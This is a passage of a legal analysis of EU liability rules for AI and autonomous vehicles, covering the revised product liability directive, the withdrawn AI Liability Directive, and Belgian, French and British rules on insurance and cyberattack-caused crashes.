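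The new directive does not compensate the rejected job applicant. It covers individuals for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. According to its preamble, discrimination and purely economic losses do not by themselves lead to liability. In *Product Liability Directive*, a statement for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties issued when negotiators reached a deal, Shrishak (2023) welcomed the inclusion of software but argued that the directive failed to protect people from harm.

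Belgium and the other member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, as Altius' *The new Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains. If a state misses the deadline, victims there normally cannot rely on the directive directly against a private company. Courts would have to interpret the old national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they may not be able to interpret a statute that covers only tangible goods as covering software.

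### Producers, operators and strict liability

In *The European AI Liability Directives*, Hacker (2022) considered the Commission's whole approach half-hearted and wanted a single regulation that fully harmonised the rules. A regulation applies directly in every EU country, so victims would not have to wait for national legislation. Hacker also argued that the Commission's division between fault-based and strict liability was fictional, because a court looking for a defect has to ask much the same questions as one looking for fault.

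Mayrhofer's *Product Liability in the Age of AI* argues that a machine is not defective if it meets every written standard, causes fewer accidents than people or competing machines, and can't be improved at a reasonable cost. The manufacturer then owes nothing to the rare person the machine injures, even though the manufacturer and its customers all benefit from it. A presumption of defect doesn't help, since the manufacturer can rebut it by proving that the machine was not defective. Hacker and Mayrhofer would therefore add truly strict liability, which requires only that the machine's risk led to the damage. Hacker would apply it to some high-risk AI, and Mayrhofer to particularly dangerous products of any kind.

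They would still have to decide who should be liable. Mayrhofer relies on Wagner's argument that liability should fall on whoever still has some control over the digital system. This is usually the manufacturer, which chooses the algorithms and training data, while the customer may do little more than switch the machine on. The manufacturer can also buy insurance and include the cost in the price. But someone injured by an autonomous machine while passing a building site can easily find the construction firm, whereas the manufacturer may be on another continent. Mayrhofer would therefore make commercial users ensure that victims can enforce claims against the manufacturer. A user that failed to do so would have to pay the victim and could then try to recover the money.

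In a 2025 study for Parliament, Bertolini criticised the AI Liability Directive as complicated, of limited practical use, and likely to produce fragmentation. He recommended making a single operator strictly liable for high-risk systems, and considered harmonising general tort law unnecessary and politically difficult. A special strict liability rule would avoid most of that harmonisation, because courts would not need a common European concept of fault.

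Wagner and Bertolini disagree less than the words "producer" and "operator" suggest. Bertolini had argued in a 2020 study that strict liability should fall on the party best able to control and manage the risk. For a system that arrives finished and receives all its updates from its manufacturer, that party may well be the producer. They would disagree more about a hospital that retrains a robot on its own patients. But the new directive treats a business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control as a manufacturer, so the hospital might be liable under a producer-based system too.

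### The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive

Negotiations on the AI Liability Directive stopped while the EU finished the AI Act. By the time the Commission circulated its updated text in July 2024, the product liability reform was nearly complete, and some legislators doubted that the EU needed another directive. According to the European Parliament's tracking page, *AI liability directive*, the internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary. It asked the legal affairs committee, which was in charge of the proposal, to recommend rejecting it. According to Inside Global Tech's *The Future of the AI Liability Directive* (2025), a coalition of member states also strongly opposed the directive.

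A six-week public consultation on the proposed AI Liability Directive opened on 3 February 2025. Only eight days later, the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in its annual work programme because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". According to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*, the Commission said it would assess whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach.

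The announcement followed a Paris summit where US vice-president JD Vance criticised European regulation of AI. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that American pressure may have influenced the decision, but points out that the proposal's prospects were already poor. The opposition in the Council and the internal market committee supports this view.

Some members of Parliament and some governments objected to the withdrawal, and Poland, which then chaired the Council, had been interested in continuing work on the proposal. At the end of July, a Commission spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that the Commission had considered their views and confirmed the withdrawal, which became official in October 2025.

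Axel Voss, who had written Parliament's 2020 draft and was leading its work on the directive, accused the Commission of choosing "a Wild West approach that only benefits Big Tech" (quoted by the law firm Wiggin). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, defended the decision by arguing that the directive would have led to fragmented rules across the member states, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025).

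This reverses the Commission's original argument that, without EU rules, companies and victims would face 27 different liability regimes. Nannini, in *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity*, uses the same argument against the withdrawal and adds that simpler-looking regulation can leave businesses with more complicated law. Virkkunen's argument has some merit, because the directive relied on national concepts of fault and allowed countries to be more generous to victims. But withdrawing it leaves those concepts just as different and drops its common rules on disclosure and causation.

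How much victims lost through the withdrawal is disputed. Enza Iannopollo, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Silicon Republic that it would not change much. This is plausible for people with physical injuries, because the Revised Product Liability Directive gives them similar help with evidence and does not require them to prove fault. It is less convincing for people with purely economic losses, and for anyone claiming against a careless user of AI instead of a producer.

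Rimkute (2025) argues in *AI Liability After the AILD Withdrawal* that EU law still governs such claims alongside national law. EU law requires national courts to give people an effective way to enforce their EU rights, so a court may have to relax a rule of evidence that would make enforcement practically impossible. The job applicant could use this argument because she has an EU right to equal treatment. A company that lost money because another firm carelessly relied on an AI forecast would find the argument harder to use, unless it could identify an EU right that the other firm had infringed.

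## Autonomous vehicles: accidents, insurance and cyberattacks

A pedestrian injured in traffic depends less on these reforms than the job applicant does, because EU law already requires cars to have liability insurance. Dheu's doctorate is about whether that insurance, and the liability law behind it, suits self-driving cars. According to the abstract of *Autonomous vehicles crashing the law?*, the plan was to judge whether the existing rules were suitable and then consider recommendations for changing them.

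### A car without a clear driver

Most traffic law assumes that every vehicle has a driver. Dheu's blog post *Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Obstacles paving the Road (part 1)* (2019), written for the research network Safer Autonomous Systems, discusses what happens when a vehicle no longer has one. The post uses the SAE scale, an engineering classification that runs from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (full automation). Up to level 3, a human has to drive or be ready to take over. At levels 4 and 5, the system does most or all of the driving.

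Dheu expected the driver to become a passenger or "user", and asked whether someone who can still take back control would count as a driver. Dheu also raised the idea of treating the software as a "cyber driver", but wondered whether giving the vehicle some kind of legal status would be "pure legal overstretching".

One of the post's examples is the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which requires a driver who controls the car at all times. A 2016 amendment accepted automated systems that the driver can override or switch off. Dheu thought the amended rule might work up to level 3 automation but seemed incompatible with levels 4 and 5. An article of the convention in force since July 2022 reduces this obstacle by letting an automated driving system satisfy the driver requirement if it complies with the technical rules and national law, but it does not settle who pays after a crash.

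The doctorate's abstract suggests treating autonomous cars as "mobility systems", which could reshuffle and blur the roles of the people involved and force lawyers to rethink transport. In the 2020 Safer Autonomous Systems post *Living the life of a legal researcher at KU Leuven's Centre*, Dheu describes a new mobility "eco-system" of many interacting components and many actors, some only loosely linked.

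In a driverless taxi service, one company might build the car, another write the driving software, a third supply the maps, and a fleet operator watch from a control room. The passenger only chooses the destination. Several companies now share the tasks a human driver would do, such as watching the road and deciding whether it is safe to set off in fog. A legislator who wants to keep the driver's legal duties has to assign them to one of these companies or divide them up.

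Dheu and Ducuing's 2020 article on the "New Vehicle" is a roadmap for this kind of rethinking. A manufacturer has a better chance of avoiding liability for a lost signal if the vehicle is defined as only the machine on the road, because the loss is then an outside event. If the definition also includes the data connection and the servers behind it, the loss is a failure of the vehicle. The Revised Product Liability Directive leans towards the wider definition, since it covers digital services that a product needs to work.

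### A pedestrian injured in Belgium

Suppose a privately owned car is driving itself at level 3 through Ghent and fails to brake for a pedestrian on a crossing. The pedestrian breaks a hip, which leads to €80,000 in medical costs, lost earnings and pain. The crash also destroys the pedestrian's private laptop, worth €1,200.

The victim has to rely on Belgium's existing law, the subject of the chapter *Autonomous Vehicles and Civil Liability in Belgium* by Dheu, De Bruyne and colleagues (2024). Book 6 of the Civil Code changed part of that law when it took effect in January 2025, after the chapter appeared. The victim can combine several claims, because in the text that Belgium's Chambre des représentants adopted, applying one provision of Book 6 does not normally exclude the others.

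The pedestrian could start by arguing that the driver was at fault. It would be enough to show that the driver ignored a warning to take over, or switched the system on in weather it could not handle. If the car gave no warning, the driver can plead *force majeure*, meaning that it was impossible to comply with the rule. Book 6 makes this defence somewhat easier, because the event no longer has to be unforeseeable or unavoidable, although courts may still consider whether it was. The driver could argue that a car that suddenly breaks the traffic rules is like a heart attack at the wheel, because it happens independently of the driver's will. This argument seems good at level 3, where the driver is allowed to look away, but it is much weaker at level 2, where the driver has to watch the road because the system makes mistakes. The defence also fails if the driver's own fault made compliance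 impossible.

The second possible defendant is the custodian, whom Belgian law holds strictly liable for a defective thing. Book 6 presumes that the owner is the custodian, unless the owner proves that someone else has custody. Courts used to define a defect as an abnormal characteristic, one that made the thing deviate from its normal model. Software flaws were hard to fit within this test, since every car of the same model may have the same flaw and an owner could argue that the car was normal. Under Book 6, a thing is defective if one of its characteristics prevents it from providing the safety that people are entitled to expect in the circumstances.

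This is the test used in product liability. In *Liability for Damage Caused by Autonomous Vehicles*, De Bruyne and Tanghe (2017) warned that for autonomous vehicles it came close to demanding absolute safety. That is hard on a manufacturer, and even harder on a private owner, who cannot redesign the braking software.

The rule also may not apply to AI. De Rey (2025) points out in *The Reform of Belgian Tort Law* that it covers only tangible things and that the Belgian legislature paid little attention to AI during the reform. This probably doesn't matter for the car in Ghent, because the pedestrian can treat the whole car as the defective thing. It could matter if a driverless taxi received a wrong instruction from a remote server while everything on board worked properly.

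*Force majeure*, in the form described above, is a defence to fault but not to a custodian's liability for a defective car. A driver who proves that the car did something nobody could have expected also provides strong evidence that the car was unsafe. If the driver is also the owner, the evidence that defeats the fault claim may therefore help establish the driver's liability as custodian.

The manufacturer is the third possible defendant. As De Rey explains, the legislature only moved the old product liability statute into Book 6 of the Code, without yet implementing the new directive. The usual difficulties of proving a defect therefore remain for cars already on the road. The Belgian rules also deduct €500 from compensation for property damage, so the pedestrian would get at most €700 for the laptop. The new directive abolishes this deduction.

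Cars can also outlast the period for claims against their producer. De Bruyne and Werbrouck (2018), in *Merging self-driving cars with the Law*, put the average age of a car at about twelve to fifteen years, while claims against the producer expire after ten. They asked whether a software update makes the car a new product and restarts the ten-year period. If it does, a producer that sells a car in 2018 and updates it in 2027 could have to pay in 2036 for brakes that have not changed since the sale. Otherwise, victims of accidents involving older cars have no claim against the producer. Under the new directive, the ten years restart only after a substantial modification, so routine updates will not give these victims a claim.

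### Who pays first, and whom the insurer can sue

The pedestrian can claim the €80,000 directly from the car's insurer without relying on fault or a defect. Article 29bis of Belgium's motor insurance act, the Moniteur belge's *Loi relative à l'assurance obligatoire de la responsabilité en matière de véhicules* (1989), requires the insurer to compensate injured pedestrians, cyclists and passengers, whoever was at fault and whether a human or a computer was driving. The main exception is for victims over fourteen who wanted both the accident and its consequences. The laptop is the only loss the scheme doesn't cover, so the pedestrian has to rely on fault or a defect to claim for it.

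After paying, the insurer takes over the pedestrian's rights (subrogation) against anyone else who is liable under ordinary law, most obviously the manufacturer. The new directive expressly allows claims by someone who has taken over the victim's rights, so its rules on disclosure and presumptions will also help insurers prove a defect.

The insurer can sometimes also recover from its own customer. In 2010 Belgium's Court of Cassation held that an insurer that has paid under article 29bis may use the rights of recourse in its contract, which typically cover conduct such as drunk driving. These rights will be less useful if the customer was not driving.

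In *L'impact de l'essor de la voiture autonome sur le secteur des assurances*, a master's thesis at the University of Liège, Thomas expects liability to shift from drivers to producers as automation increases, and considers making producers buy the compulsory insurance. The insurance would still be tied to the vehicle, and buyers would pay for it through the purchase price.

Whether the present system already puts the cost on manufacturers depends on how often insurers sue them. Proving a software defect could easily cost more than €80,000, so an insurer with one such claim may prefer to pay it and raise premiums. Car owners would then pay for the manufacturer's mistake, and the manufacturer would have less reason to fix it. An insurer with forty similar claims about the same model has much stronger evidence and much more to gain financially by suing.

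### The person in the driver's seat

If the car in Ghent had swerved into a wall instead and injured the person behind the wheel, Article 29bis would not apply, because it excludes drivers. The EU's motor insurance directive, *Directive 2009/103/CE du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2009), would not help either, since it requires cover for injuries to passengers other than the driver. The injured person would need optional driver's insurance or have to prove a defect.

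Whether the motor insurer pays therefore depends on Dheu's question of who still counts as a driver. The insurer pays if the person behind the wheel is legally a passenger but not if they are legally a driver, even though the driver may have done as little as the passenger in the next seat.

French law has the same difficulty. Under the traffic accident law of 5 July 1985, the victim only has to show that a vehicle was involved, as a course by the French online law university UNJF explains. The courts treated the law as an independent system of compensation, although some scholars had seen it as a variation on ordinary liability. Pedestrians normally lose their claim for injuries only if their own inexcusable fault was the sole cause of the accident. Drivers can claim against another vehicle's insurer, but their own fault can reduce or eliminate the compensation. An owner who is driving alone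 and hits a wall cannot claim against anyone under this law.

In Britain, by contrast, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires an automated vehicle's insurer to pay the victims if the vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then claim against whoever was responsible. Bristows' *Who's going to drive you home* (2018) describes this as giving injured people a single defendant, with the insurer and manufacturer sorting out their shares afterwards. Under the act, the person in the driver's seat can also claim as a victim from the car's insurer without proving a defect, unless the accident was wholly due to that person's negligence in letting the car drive itself when this was inappropriate.

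The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a system for authorising such vehicles. Each authorised vehicle has a company responsible for how it drives, and the person in the driver's seat (the "user-in-charge") is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. The government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

For someone behind the wheel, the British rule is clearly better, but it applies only to authorised vehicles while they are driving themselves. If a human was driving, a British pedestrian has to prove negligence, so after some crashes the parties will argue about who was in control just before the impact. Belgian and French pedestrians are compensated automatically in either case. A legislator could combine the two approaches by keeping automatic compensation for pedestrians and extending it to people whose car was driving itself.

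### When an attacker causes the crash

Suppose the car in Ghent failed to brake because an attacker had disabled the brakes through a weakness in its wireless connection. In the 2019 poster, Dheu asked whether technological interdependencies would make damage harder to attribute. An attack adds another party, who is more clearly to blame than anyone else but may be impossible to find.

The pedestrian in Belgium will probably still receive the €80,000. Article 29bis applies even if the driver caused the damage deliberately, though a remote attacker may not count as a driver. The act also allows insurers to exclude the liability of people who have seized a vehicle by theft or violence, in which case Belgium's motor guarantee fund pays. The courts would have to decide whether taking over a car by radio is theft, but their answer should mostly affect whether the insurer or the fund pays.

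In France, the act of a third party is no defence against a claim under the 1985 law, and motor policies must also cover people who control the vehicle without permission. But French courts do not regard a deliberate collision as an accident, so the victim of a targeted attack might have to apply to the fund for victims of crime. The British act of 2018 has a different gap, because it defines a vehicle as driving itself only when no individual is controlling it. The act should apply if the attacker merely disabled the brakes, but if the attacker was steering, the insurer could argue that it does not.

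The insurer that pays will look for someone to sue, again most likely the manufacturer. Under the new product liability directive, courts assessing whether a product is defective must consider safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements. For cars, these include UN rules on managing cybersecurity, which have applied in the EU to new types of vehicle since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. A manufacturer that breaks them risks a presumption that the car was defective.

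However, a successful attack does not in itself prove that a car is defective. People are entitled to expect a car to resist an amateur following published instructions, but it is less clear that they are entitled to expect it to resist a foreign intelligence service that has spent a year looking for a way in. The directive leaves courts to decide where between these cases the public's legitimate expectations end.

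Liability for a cyberattack will often depend on software updates. A manufacturer that learns of a weakness but supplies no update before the attack cannot defend itself by arguing that the car was safe when it left the factory. If it supplied an update and the owner refused to install it, the directive's preamble treats the problem as beyond the manufacturer's control. The owner may then be at fault and would struggle to plead *force majeure*. British law deals with this through the insurance contract. An insurer may refuse to pay an insured person who failed to install an update that they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. It must still pay other victims, but can recover the money from the person who failed to install the update.

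The manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the victim by blaming the attacker. Under both the 1985 directive and the new one, a producer remains fully liable if a defect and a third party's act together caused the damage. Belgian law applies the same principle more generally. De Rey explains that under Book 6, people liable for the same damage can each owe the victim the whole amount and then claim against one another. Book 6 excuses defendants whose connection to the damage is so distant that holding them responsible would be clearly unreasonable, but that should rarely help a manufacturer whose security flaw let the attacker in. The manufacturer would have a claim against the attacker, but it may never be able to enforce it.

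Under the European Parliament's 2020 draft, the deployer of a system outside the high-risk list would have had to compensate the victim if a third party had interfered with the system and was untraceable or had no money. De Bruyne and Dheu noted in their blog post that this rule seemed to refer to cybersecurity.

The rule fits oddly with the rest of the draft. It would have covered level 3 cars but not the high-risk vehicles at levels 4 and 5. Deployers of those vehicles could have escaped strict liability by proving *force majeure*, which the draft left to national law. If a national court accepted an unprecedented attack as *force majeure*, the victim of a fully driverless car could have been worse off than the victim of a less automated one. A court could have avoided this by treating attacks as a normal risk of operating a connected car, which seems the better reading. The Commission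 did not include the rule in its 2022 proposals.

### One attack on many cars

Insurers can cope with ordinary crashes because most are unrelated, but this is less true when vehicles share software. In *Cybersecurity Breaches in Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, Abuelenin argues that uniform software across a fleet makes it more likely that attackers will exploit many vehicles at once, and that current insurance rules do not fully address this risk.

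Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 cars, and each has a one in a thousand chance per year of causing an injury that costs €50,000. The insurer expects 100 claims a year, or €5 million. If the crashes are independent, the standard deviation is about 10 claims, so the insurer will very rarely face more than 130. Now suppose one attack makes 2% of the cars crash on the same afternoon. That is 2,000 claims, or €100 million, as much as the insurer expects to pay in twenty normal years. If such an attack happens once a century, it adds only €1 million a year to the average cost, or €10 per customer. But charging each customer another €10 a year will not have raised the €100 million by the time the attack happens.

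Motor insurers cannot solve this by excluding cyberattacks, because EU law rarely lets them use policy exclusions against injured third parties. They can buy reinsurance or sue the manufacturer. But every insurer of affected cars would sue the same manufacturer at once, and it might not have enough money either. The 1985 directive let countries cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect, at no less than €70 million. The new directive has no such cap, which is better for victims as long as the manufacturer stays solvent.

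*The Liability for Cybersecurity Breaches*, an article about mass hacking, concludes that a national compensation body with a guarantee fund would be the best solution for everyone involved. Thomas considers a similar fund for technological risks, alongside compulsory insurance for producers. EU countries must already have bodies that compensate victims of uninsured and unidentified vehicles, and a 2021 amendment requires them to protect victims when a motor insurer becomes insolvent.

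The fund would be difficult to finance. If motor insurers finance it through levies, a large attack would drain both the fund and the insurers that have to refill it. Contributions from manufacturers would help, and those with poor security could pay more. The fund would probably also need a state guarantee to cover an attack on most of the cars in a country.
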